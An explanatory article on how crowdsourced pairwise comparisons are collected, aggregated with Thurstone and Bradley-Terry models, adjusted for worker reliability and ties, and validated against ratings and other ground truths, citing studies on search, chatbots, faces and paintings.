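# Crowdsourced pairwise comparisons as human preference data: how they are collected, scored and tested as ground truth

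## What a pairwise comparison measures and what could count as its ground truth

A pairwise comparison, or side-by-side comparison, is a task in which a person sees two items and chooses one to answer a stated question, such as which photo is clearer or which reply is more helpful. Researchers collect many such choices, often from crowd workers (people paid per task through an online platform), and use them to rank the items. Search companies use the method to test changes to their search engines, and AI developers use it to compare chatbots and to train models on what people prefer.

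Pairwise comparisons are useful when there is no single correct answer to label. Anyone can check whether a photo labelled "cat" shows a cat, and many of the best-known machine-learning datasets assume a single correct answer of this kind, as Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) note in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, which introduces a dataset of 250,249 comparisons of faces by age. There is no such answer for which of two search results or chatbot replies is better. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to build a sentence from the words "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One reply has a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and another warns against jumping in without a swimsuit. Both do what the prompt asked. When people vote on such pairs, their votes serve as the ground truth, and the votes themselves then need to be checked.

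### From choices to a ranking

The question workers are asked determines what their votes measure. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) paid workers on the platform CrowdFlower to compare web pages. Each worker saw a search query, a description of it and two documents, and answered "Which document is more relevant to the query?" In one version, workers had to pick one of the documents, and in another they could also call the two equivalent. If workers had been asked which page was better written, the same pairs might have produced a different ranking.

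Turning votes into scores or a ranking is known as aggregation. Suppose three people vote on each pair drawn from items A, B and C:

| Pair | Votes that fit one order | Votes that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| B or C | B 2, C 1 | B 2, C 1 |
| A or C | A 3, C 0 | A 1, C 2 |

The simplest aggregation counts wins. In the middle column, A has five, B three and C one, so the ranking is A, B, C. (Many studies instead fit a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry, which gives each item a score and uses the two scores to calculate each item's chance of winning.) In the right-hand column, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every item has three wins, and any ranking contradicts at least one majority. This can happen even when every voter is consistent. If one person ranks the items A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, their combined votes produce this cycle.

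That possibility matters more in crowdsourcing, because different workers usually judge the three pairs, and their judgments form a consistent order only if the workers agree. Hui and Berberich measured how often this happens, using twelve queries with twelve documents each. They collected at least three judgments on every pair and checked all 220 triples of documents per query. When workers had to choose one document, the combined judgments were consistent in 96% of triples on average. Random choices would give 75%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. When workers could also answer "equivalent", the figure fell to 75%, compared with 48% for random answers. Most of the inconsistencies came from ties, and only 32% of triples with two or more ties were consistent. People may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still see one between A and C.

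Consistency also affects how many comparisons researchers need. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) explain in *Assessing top-k preferences* that ranking n items takes on the order of n log n comparisons if researchers can rely on consistency, but may require comparing every pair if they can't. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 10,000 comparisons versus 499,500.

### From lifted weights to chatbots

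The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. A person lifts two weights and says which is heavier, and the experimenter, who knows the weights, records how often the answer is right. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, extended this to attributes that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. His starting point was that the same item does not make the same impression every time. Two samples of nearly equal quality will often trade places, and two very different ones hardly ever will, so the share of votes indicates how far apart the items are. In the simplest version of his law,

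S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items on the scale, x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of votes for item 1, and the unit is the spread of impressions that a single item makes. A 90% share gives an x of 1.28 and a 55% share gives 0.13, which puts the first pair about ten times as far apart as the second.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of nineteen crimes and had them underline the more serious one in each pair, guessing if necessary. He conceded that the seriousness they perceived might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard, but he wanted to measure it anyway. He also saw that this was harder than comparing weights, where the experimenter knows the true values and studies the observer. The values for the crimes were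 unknown and had to be estimated from the students' choices alone.

According to Clarke and colleagues, researchers who evaluate search engines had taken up pairwise comparison by 1990 as an alternative to grading each document separately. In one evaluation exercise they describe, assessors gave the top grade to 55 different passages answering which foods are high in iron. One passage was a comprehensive list and another was mostly about the vitamins in broccolini, a difference that is obvious when the two are side by side. Google (2008) described showing its evaluators whole sets of results side by side. In *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, Google reports 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, in which paid raters saw results with and without a proposed change and gave their preference and their reasons.

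Platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it possible to pay thousands of strangers to make comparisons, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, applied the method to chatbots. Developers now rely more on model judges, which are language models that compare outputs in place of people, but human votes are still used to check them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists human preferences as an important reference for validating such judges. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) calls human evaluation "the natural ground truth" for generated text, though too expensive to collect in every case. That study compared the rankings of model judges with the votes of nine people. One judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, and another's had almost no correlation. However, the people made only several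 dozen comparisons per text generator, enough to separate only broad tiers.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

In work on comparison data, "ground truth" can refer to an external reference, a ranking computed from the full dataset, or a set of held-out votes, so a good score means something different in each case.

An external reference is an answer recorded independently of the votes, such as a person's age from a birth date. In *Crowdsourced Top-k Algorithms*, Zhang, Li and Feng had three workers judge every pair in four collections and compared the majority vote with the known answer. The majority was right on 98.6% of pairs for which image was clearer, 88.4% for which photo contained more people, 85.2% for which person was younger, and 76.6% for which historical event came first. Such scores are direct evidence that a crowd can recover the property in question, but they are available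 only where the answer is already known and the votes were not strictly needed. They don't guarantee that workers who can order faces by age can also order search results by usefulness. Accuracy varied by 22 percentage points across just these four questions, all of which have answers, and that is a reason not to apply a score from one task to another.

Where no such record exists, researchers often compute a ranking from all the votes and check how closely a smaller sample reproduces it. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) does this with the Borda score, an item's average probability of beating another item. The study treated scores from 4,096 comparisons as a "(surrogate) ground truth" and measured how far scores from 8 to 256 comparisons differed from them. A close match shows that fewer comparisons would have been enough, but not that the large set was right. If workers tend to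 pick the brighter photo whatever the question, 256 votes and 4,096 votes will both favor bright photos.

The full-data ranking may also be partly due to chance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that most comparisons in large human preference datasets have small margins and would need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. For example, if 52% of people prefer one item in a pair, it takes about 2,500 votes on that pair before the result is two standard errors from an even split.

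Held-out votes are votes that researchers set aside while computing the ranking and then try to predict from it. Pavlichenko and Ustalov propose a test close to this for their dataset, deleting some of the comparisons and seeing how well an algorithm recovers them. Thurstone did an early, similar check on his crime scale. From the positions of seduction and forgery, he calculated that 83% of the students should call seduction worse, and 82% had. This was easier than predicting fresh votes, because those votes had gone into the scale. On a few other pairs he missed by 8 or 9 percentage points. The scale also ranked rape first, above homicide, because of how the two fared against the other seventeen offenses, although 56% of students who compared them directly chose homicide as the more serious. Thurstone allowed that this discrepancy could be noise.

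Success on held-out votes shows that a ranking can predict the choices of similar people on similar pairs. A perfect score is impossible when people disagree about the same pair. If 60% of voters prefer A to B, even the best predictor will get about 40% of their votes wrong. A mistake that most voters share is as easy to predict as a sound judgment, so a model that reproduces it will score well.

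### Repeatable votes that measure something else

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated with the same or different people. Validity is how well the votes measure the quality that researchers take them to measure. Comparisons with full-data rankings or held-out votes mostly test reliability, while testing validity requires evidence from outside the votes.

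Averaged ratings can be highly reliable and still match the truth only moderately well, as a study of age guesses shows. In *Cognitive function has a stronger correlation with perceived age* (Umeda‐Kameyama et al., 2020), five geriatricians and five clinical psychologists each estimated the ages of 124 patients at a Tokyo hospital from photographs. They rated single photographs rather than comparing pairs, but the same logic applies. The average of the ten guesses had a reliability of 0.941 out of 1, so another ten similar raters should produce nearly the same averages. Its correlation with the patients' real ages was only 0.560. Noise among the raters explains very little of that shortfall, since the standard correction for it raises the correlation to only about 0.58. Some of the rest is due to the sample, because most patients were between 70 and 90 and a narrow age range lowers the correlation.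 But averaging removes only the errors on which raters differ, so adding raters would not correct an error they all share, as might happen if a lined face makes a patient look older to everyone.

Whether the guesses measured the wrong thing depends on their purpose. They were mediocre estimates of real age but better signs of frailty than real age was. Perceived age tracked the patients' scores on a vitality test more closely than real age did (correlations of −0.49 and −0.28), and among women it also tracked scores on a cognition test more closely. Votes on search results or chatbot answers can likewise be a stable measure of something other than the quality named in the question, such as length or confident tone.

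Economists who ask people how much they value goods with no market price have long had to judge the answers without knowing the correct ones. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) describe three ways to do this. Researchers can compare the answers with a measure closer to the truth (criterion validity), check whether different measures of the same thing agree (convergent validity), or check whether the answers change when theory predicts they should (theoretical validity). Alexander and Kling applied the third test to six language models, which had to vote as advisers to a household on taxes for cleaner water. Support should fall as the tax rises. But Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Its answers were perfectly repeatable but took no account of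 price.

Pairwise votes allow similar tests. For example, swapping the left and right items should not change the winner, and a deliberately damaged copy of an item should lose to the original. Votes must pass such tests to count as ground truth, but as Alexander and Kling point out, consistent votes are not necessarily accurate.

### Balance among items and balance among voters

A comparison dataset described as demographically balanced may be balanced in the people pictured or in the people voting. IMDB-WIKI-SbS is balanced in the people pictured. Pavlichenko and Ustalov chose 75 photos for each gender at each age from 10 to 70, so a researcher can check whether a ranking method does worse on, say, photos of women than on photos of men, using equal numbers of each. They do not report the ages or genders of the 4,091 workers who voted.

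Balance among voters matters because pooled votes average over whoever took part. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group of judges like a single observer so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items. But preferences often do split. Suppose 70% of younger people prefer design A to design B and only 40% of older people do. A panel that is 80% younger people will give A 64% of the vote, and a panel that is 80% older people will give it 46%, so the winner changes with the panel. Each panel could repeat its result indefinitely, and selecting the designs more carefully would not reveal the difference.

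## How votes become a ranking, and when theory says the ranking can be recovered

Counting wins ranks items fairly only if they have all faced similar opponents. In a large dataset, each item is usually compared with only a few others, so an item may win often because its opponents were weak. Statistical models correct for this by accounting for each opponent's strength.

### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

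Turned around, Thurstone's law gives the chance of a vote from the distance between two items:

P(i beats j) = Φ((Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / √2)

Here Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the items' positions on the scale, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

The Bradley-Terry model uses a simpler formula, in which each item has a positive score p:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). Elo ratings in chess use the same formula.

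Suppose items A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/6 (0.67), B beats C with probability 2/3 (0.67), and A beats C with probability 4/5 (0.80). B would therefore win 67% of its votes if it met only C, but 33% if it met only A. Only the ratios between scores matter, so scores of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. The odds also multiply, so if A is a 2-to-1 favorite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favorite over C, A must be a 4-to-1 favorite over C.

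The two models usually give similar answers. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, A's chance of beating C is 80.5% under Thurstone and 80% under Bradley-Terry. They differ more on lopsided pairs. If both win rates are 90%, C's chance of beating A is 0.5% under Thurstone and 1.2% under Bradley-Terry. Ameli and colleagues say researchers typically prefer Bradley-Terry because the higher probability it gives to upsets fits real data better. It is also quicker to compute, which is why *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) uses it.

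### Fitting scores to nine votes

Researchers have to estimate the scores from the votes. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Take the nine votes from the previous section that fit one order: A beat B by 2 to 1, B beat C by 2 to 1, and A beat C by 3 to 0. If the scores were equal, each vote would be a coin flip and the probability of these nine votes would be 1 in 512. With scores of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, it would be about 1 in 89.

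Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes a procedure, dating back to Zermelo, that finds the best scores by repeating one step:

new pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

Wᵢ is the number of votes item i has won, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of votes on the pair i and j. If every score starts at 1, the sum for each item is 3/2 + 3/2 = 3. A has five wins, B three and C one, so the new scores are 5/3, 3/3 and 1/3, a ratio of 5 to 3 to 1. Putting these back into the formula gives the next row, and so on:

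| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Final | 9.9 | 3.1 | 1 |

The table rescales each row so that C's score is 1. At the final scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A's predicted chance of beating C is 91%, although A won all three of their votes, and its predicted chance of beating B is 76%, although A won only two of three. The predictions differ from the raw vote shares because the model uses all nine votes to estimate each pair.

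Under the final scores, the nine votes have a probability of about 1 in 69, only slightly higher than the 1 in 89 under scores of 4, 2 and 1. So nine votes are far too few to tell whether A's score is four times C's or ten times.

### What the models assume

Both models assume that all voters share one scale. Suppose 70% of voters have scores of 4, 2 and 1 for designs A, B and C, and the other 30% have scores of 1, 2 and 4. In the pooled votes, A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 62% of the time. Bradley-Terry would predict 63% for A against C from the two 57% figures, which is very close to the actual 62%. A researcher who checked the fit would find nothing wrong, even though the fitted scores describe neither group. If the groups were the same size, every pair would split evenly and all three designs would get the same score, although no voter thought them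 equal.

Another assumption is that the win probabilities are consistent with the ranking. Ameli and colleagues define strong stochastic transitivity to mean that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C is at least the larger of those two rates. Bradley-Terry and the simple version of Thurstone's model always have this property, so they can't represent a cycle. In the cycle described in the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Bradley-Terry gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many votes are collected in those proportions.

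Some researchers avoid the assumption by ranking items by their Borda score, or average chance of winning, as Heckel, Shah and colleagues do in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016). This score exists whatever pattern the votes follow, and *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that it gives the same order as Bradley-Terry or Thurstone's model when either model is correct. However, the score depends on which items are in the pool. In the cycle, all three items score 50%. If a near-copy of C is added, B rises to 56%, because it now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A falls to 44%, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

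The fitting procedure also treats votes as independent. If one worker casts 200 of 1,000 votes and always prefers longer answers, it counts those votes as 200 separate pieces of evidence. The scores shift toward that worker's taste, and the usual margins of error come out too small.

### When an item has never lost

Suppose A had beaten B in all three votes as well, and so had never lost. If B's score is 1, the probability of those three wins is 0.75 when A's score is 10, 0.97 when it is 100, and 0.997 when it is 1,000. A higher score always fits better, so there is no best score, and a program will return whatever large number it had reached when it stopped. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same problem in terms of probabilities, with the model estimating some outcomes as certain or impossible.

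Ford showed in 1957 that a unique set of scores exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, as Hunter explains, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. In the original nine votes, C never beat A, but C beat B once and B beat A once, so a chain leads from C to A. The condition fails if one group of items wins every vote against the rest. It also fails if one group is never compared with the rest, because no votes then link their scores.

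*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that researchers can check this condition only after collecting the votes. It is more likely to hold when there are many votes and the items are close in quality. An item that wins 90% of its votes in the long run has a 35% chance of being unbeaten after ten votes, and that chance falls below 1% only after 44 votes. In a dataset with thousands of items and few votes on each, some will almost certainly be unbeaten.

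The usual fix is regularization, which pulls scores slightly toward moderate values. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item and give every real item one win and one loss against it, which creates a chain of wins between any two items. The researcher chooses a setting, λ, that determines how much these imaginary votes count, so an unbeaten item's score depends partly on that choice. For example, if the only real votes are three wins for A over B, A's estimated chance of beating B is 86% when λ is 1 and 98% when λ is 0.1.

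A prior, which is a statement of which scores are plausible before any votes come in, does the same job. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use one with two settings, a and b, which changes the fitting step to

new pᵢ = (Wᵢ + a − 1) / (Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] + b)

This version of the formula assumes that all raters are fully reliable. Its denominator never falls below b, however large pᵢ gets, so the score of an unbeaten item can't exceed (Wᵢ + a − 1)/b.

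### Estimating how reliable each worker is

So far every vote has counted equally, but some crowd workers click at random to finish quickly and others misread the question. Several models estimate each worker's reliability along with the item scores. In the formulas below, P stands for pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j.

Chen and colleagues' model, Crowd-BT, gives worker k a probability ηₖ of agreeing with the true preference:

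P(k picks i) = ηₖ P + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − P)

A perfect worker has an η of 1. A worker who clicks at random has an η of 0.5, so their votes don't affect the scores. A worker with an η of 0 reliably gives the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions, so the model reverses their votes before using them.

Crowd-BT can't make use of a worker who often picks whichever item is on the left. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that it would estimate an η near 0.5 for such a worker and lose the good answers along with the biased ones. Their model, factorBT, separates the two. When position is the only source of bias, it amounts to

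P(k picks i) = wₖ P + (1 − wₖ) Lₖ

where wₖ is the chance that the worker judges the items properly, and Lₖ is the chance of picking the side that i is on when the worker doesn't. Take a worker who judges properly 70% of the time and otherwise picks the left item nine times in ten. If A's true chance against C is 80%, this worker picks A 83% of the time when A is on the left and 59% when it is on the right. FactorBT can also handle other irrelevant features, such as a recognizable page design. Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, offers a similar model in its software, where the documentation for *NoisyBradleyTerry* lists a skill for each worker and a bias, defined as the probability of choosing the left item.

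Aczel and colleagues assume that rater r votes according to the Bradley-Terry model with probability qᵣ and otherwise flips a coin:

P(r picks i) = qᵣ P + (1 − qᵣ)/2

For workers better than chance, this model is the same as Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1. Unlike Crowd-BT, it cannot represent workers who are reliably wrong, and it estimates the scores differently. It uses the current scores to estimate the probability that each vote is a real judgment, then recalculates the scores with each vote weighted by that probability, and repeats. Unexpected votes therefore get less weight. For example, if a worker has a q of 0.8 and the current scores give A an 80% chance of beating C, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.86 and a vote for C gets 0.62.

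In all of these models a careless worker makes mistakes even on obvious pairs. At a q of 0.8, the error rate never falls below 10%. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead use a formula in which reliability β stretches or shrinks the difference between the items:

P(s picks i) = pᵢ^β / (pᵢ^β + pⱼ^β)

For a worker with a β of 0.5, 4-to-1 odds become 2-to-1 and 10,000-to-1 odds become 100-to-1, so the worker still gets nearly every obvious pair right. This formula suits workers who pay attention but can't see fine differences, while the coin-flip formula suits workers whose attention lapses.

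Because these models have no answer key, they rate workers largely by how well they agree with everyone else. That is reasonable when a true answer exists, but it can penalize people with unusual tastes. Bugakova and colleagues note that an honest minority may prefer the document that most people rank lower. In the design example, where 70% of voters have scores of 4, 2 and 1 and 30% have the reverse, Crowd-BT can fit the votes perfectly by giving the majority an η of 1 and the minority an η of 0. It then counts the minority's votes in favor of the designs they liked least. Aczel and colleagues' model would tend to push the minority's q toward 0 and ignore their votes.

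The votes alone can't show which group is reliable. In Crowd-BT, reversing the ranking and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the fit unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore start by assuming that all workers are good or, if many may not be, test them on a few questions with known answers. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption that each comparison has a hidden true preference. They mean this as a statistical summary of differing opinions, not as the one correct answer, but a worker who departs from the hidden preference still gets a lower reliability score.

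### Ties

The basic formulas don't allow a worker to call two items equal. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each item, as the creators of Chatbot Arena did, according to Ameli and colleagues. A pair that 100 people call equal then counts the same as a pair that splits them 50 to 50, even though everyone in the second case has a preference.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. With a threshold θ greater than 1, the chance of a win is

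P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

and whatever remains after both items' chances of winning is the chance of a tie. This fits the inconsistent ties that Hui and Berberich found, since two gaps below the threshold can add up to one above it.

Davidson's 1970 model sets the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie in the ratio pᵢ : pⱼ : θ√(pᵢpⱼ). It can predict the same share of ties as Rao and Kupper's model for evenly matched items but a different share for unequal ones. For example, with θ at 2 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1 in Davidson's, both predict that a third of votes on equal items will be ties. For items with scores of 4 and 1, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 22% ties and Davidson's predicts 29%.

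Both models use a single θ for every pair. When Ameli and colleagues fitted them to Chatbot Arena votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary by chatbot cut those errors by about two orders of magnitude, so how often people call two answers equal apparently depends on more than the gap in quality.

### How many comparisons a ranking needs

*Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) explains why ranking n items from randomly chosen pairs takes on the order of n² comparisons, even if no vote is ever wrong. Two items next to each other in the ranking compare the same way with all the others, so only a direct comparison can show which is better. With 1,000 items, the random choices have to include nearly all 999 neighboring pairs, which means collecting most of the possible pairs.

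Adaptive methods choose each pair based on earlier answers. Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, picks one item at random, compares all the others with it, and divides them into a better and a worse group. It then repeats this within each group. Items in different groups never need to be compared with each other, which reduces the total to the order of n log n comparisons for n items.

But one wrong vote can put an item in the wrong half of the ranking. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that the total number of places items are out of position is at most twice the sum of the rank gaps in the wrongly judged pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, most mistakes involve items close together, so these gaps are usually small. If the scores are spread fairly evenly, the average item ends up about the same number of places off after a single sort, however many items there are.

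Getting nearly every item into its exact place takes repeated sorting. The proof requires on the order of n(log n)⁶ comparisons, which grows more slowly than n² but is much larger at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 items it is about 100 million, ignoring constants, so the theorem is not a guide to how many comparisons to collect in practice. The experiments never used more than about ten sorts and still produced better rankings than random pairs did.

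Braverman and Mossel's method also recovers an order with about n log n comparisons, but as Maystre and Grossglauser describe it, in their model every vote has the same small chance of being wrong. Items next to each other in the ranking are then as easy to order as items far apart. In practice, voters may split almost evenly between neighboring items, and ordering such a pair takes a great many votes, whichever method selects it.

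Adaptive methods can choose workers as well as pairs. Chen and colleagues balance using the next vote to settle an uncertain pair against using it to check a worker on a pair whose answer is already fairly clear. In their tests, this reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labeling cost.

Researchers who fix the pairs in advance must decide which ones to include. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this choice for a family of models that includes Thurstone's and Bradley-Terry. It treats the items as points in a comparison graph, with a link between each pair that workers compare. With the best graphs, the average squared error of a score is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of votes, so twice as many items need twice as many votes for the same precision. Comparing every pair achieves this, and so does comparing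 every item with one central item, up to a constant factor.

Rankings are much less accurate when items are arranged in a long line and compared only with their neighbors. Researchers then have to estimate the difference between the first and last items by adding up all the differences in between, along with their errors. Accuracy also suffers when a single compared pair connects two large groups, because any estimate of how one group ranks against the other depends on that pair. In both cases, the worst-case error exceeds that of the best layouts by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items.

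Shah and colleagues tested the theory on Mechanical Turk by having workers judge the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs, and distances between cities. For each task they assigned 140 workers at random to one of five layouts. Comparing all pairs gave the most accurate scores, and the line layout gave the least accurate.

These results are about the accuracy of scores, which is easier to achieve than an exact order. When more items fall within the same range of quality, neighboring items are closer together, so scores precise enough to order 100 items may leave much of the order of 1,000 items to chance.

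### When comparisons beat ratings

A rating is a number and a comparison is only a choice between two options, so ratings might seem certain to carry more information. Shah and colleagues found that this depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They assumed that a rating equals the item's true quality plus random error with standard deviation σ_c, and that comparisons follow Thurstone's model with error σ in the perceived difference. With d items and n answers spread evenly, the average squared error per item is

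ratings: σ_c² × d/n

comparisons: between b₁σ² × d/n and b₂σ² × d/n

where b₁ and b₂ depend on σ and the range of quality but not on d or n. Comparisons are better if b₂σ² is less than σ_c², and ratings are better if b₁σ² is more than σ_c². Collecting more answers or adding more items doesn't change which is better. Between those limits the theory gives no verdict.

For many items of nearly equal quality, Thurstone's formula gives a more exact squared error for comparisons, about 0.79σ² × d/n. If people compare two items by silently rating each one and choosing the higher, the errors in the two ratings combine. σ² is then twice σ_c², and comparisons have 57% more squared error than the same number of ratings. Comparisons are more accurate only if seeing the items side by side reduces the error in the perceived difference by at least 20%.

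Comparisons are less suited to very unequal items. Once nearly everyone picks A over B, more votes reveal little about how much better A is, whereas ratings can still distinguish a large gap from a huge one. But the calculation leaves out that one person's 7 may be another person's 5. It also counts answers rather than working time, and Shah and colleagues found that comparisons were faster in all seven tasks they tried. Direct comparisons were also less noisy than comparisons derived from ratings in every task except judging advertising taglines.

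## Experiments that compare pairwise choices with ratings

Many researchers assume that people compare items more consistently than they rate them. Zhang and colleagues give the usual reasons: crowd workers find comparing two items easier than scoring one, and their ratings tend to be less accurate than their comparisons. People also use rating scales differently from one another, which lowers their agreement.

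Raw agreement rates favor comparisons over ratings, because two people answering at random will agree half the time when they choose between two items but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. In the best experiments, the same people judge the same items both ways, and researchers then convert each person's ratings into choices, so someone who gave A a 4 and B a 2 counts as having picked A. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

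### A simulation in which comparisons win

In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) used simulated raters to compare pairwise choices with majority voting on yes/no labels. They created 512 items, such as internet comments of varying toxicity, and 100 raters. Each rater perceived an item's toxicity with some error and had a personal threshold for calling it toxic. In one version, three raters labeled each item and the majority decided. In the other, raters compared random pairs, and an item counted as toxic if its Elo score was above average.

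Comparisons identified the toxic items more accurately when thresholds varied widely. When raters instead differed more in how toxic an item seemed to them, or when some answered at random, the two methods were equally accurate with the same number of answers, and comparisons were more accurate only if the raters made more of them. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also gave the raters a prejudice against an irrelevant feature, such as the race of the person in a profile photo. Both methods reproduced the prejudice, but majority voting exaggerated it more.

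Much of this follows from the simulation's setup. A rater's threshold affects yes/no labels but not comparisons, so voting must do worse as thresholds vary more. The simulation also defined a toxic item as one above the average, which is the cutoff the Elo method uses. On a real website where 5% of comments are toxic, comparisons could rank the comments but wouldn't show where toxicity begins.

The study also had Mechanical Turk workers make 1,640 comparisons of 41 Twitter conversations, choosing which of two showed more disagreement. The workers gave no yes/no labels, so this part of the study tests only how many comparisons a ranking needs, a number that grew roughly as n log n.

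### Experts who judged the same paintings both ways

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a closely matched test on people. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings, choosing one or calling a tie. Each specialist judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their genre.

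The experts' rankings were more alike when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and criterion. However, each expert's ranking on a criterion used either 612 comparisons or 50 ratings, so some of the extra agreement could come from averaging out mistakes over more judgments.

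In a stricter test, Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the choices derived from ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in the direct comparisons and on 29% in the derived choices. Part of the remaining gap may come from the coarse rating scale, because two paintings with the same score count as tied even if the expert could tell them apart.

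The experts did use the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. This fits the usual explanation for why ratings agree less than comparisons. But every expert rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity with the paintings may also have increased agreement in the comparisons.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7, or roughly seven hours per expert for comparisons and half an hour for ratings. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The ranking from three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, since three experts make up more of a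 panel of five than one does. Still, the experiment doesn't show that comparisons would do better than ratings given the same number of hours.

### Chatbot replies and image captions

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no clear advantage in comparing chatbot replies over rating them. They took 720 prompts, each with two replies, from a dataset Anthropic had published, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Each annotator rated single replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of the two replies to the same prompts and stated how much better it was. Two people judged every item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

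When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the ratings into choices, kappa was 0.38, and for direct choices it was 0.40, a difference small enough to be chance. Two annotators made the same choice on 59% of pairs when comparing and on 54% when rating. But they also picked opposite replies more often when comparing (19% of pairs against 14%), because the ratings produced more cases in which one of them had no preference. On the full scales, agreement was slightly higher for ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 against 0.43. (Weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.)

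The difference from the painting study may arise because comparing removes disagreement about how to use a scale but not about what to look for. Zhao and colleagues gave their experts five criteria with written descriptions of each score. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had to decide for themselves, in both formats, whether a harmless reply was better than a helpful one.

Each annotator's direct choices also matched the choices implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, although outright reversals made up just 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. But people often change their answers when they repeat the same task, and the study didn't have annotators repeat one, so ordinary inconsistency could also explain the mismatch.

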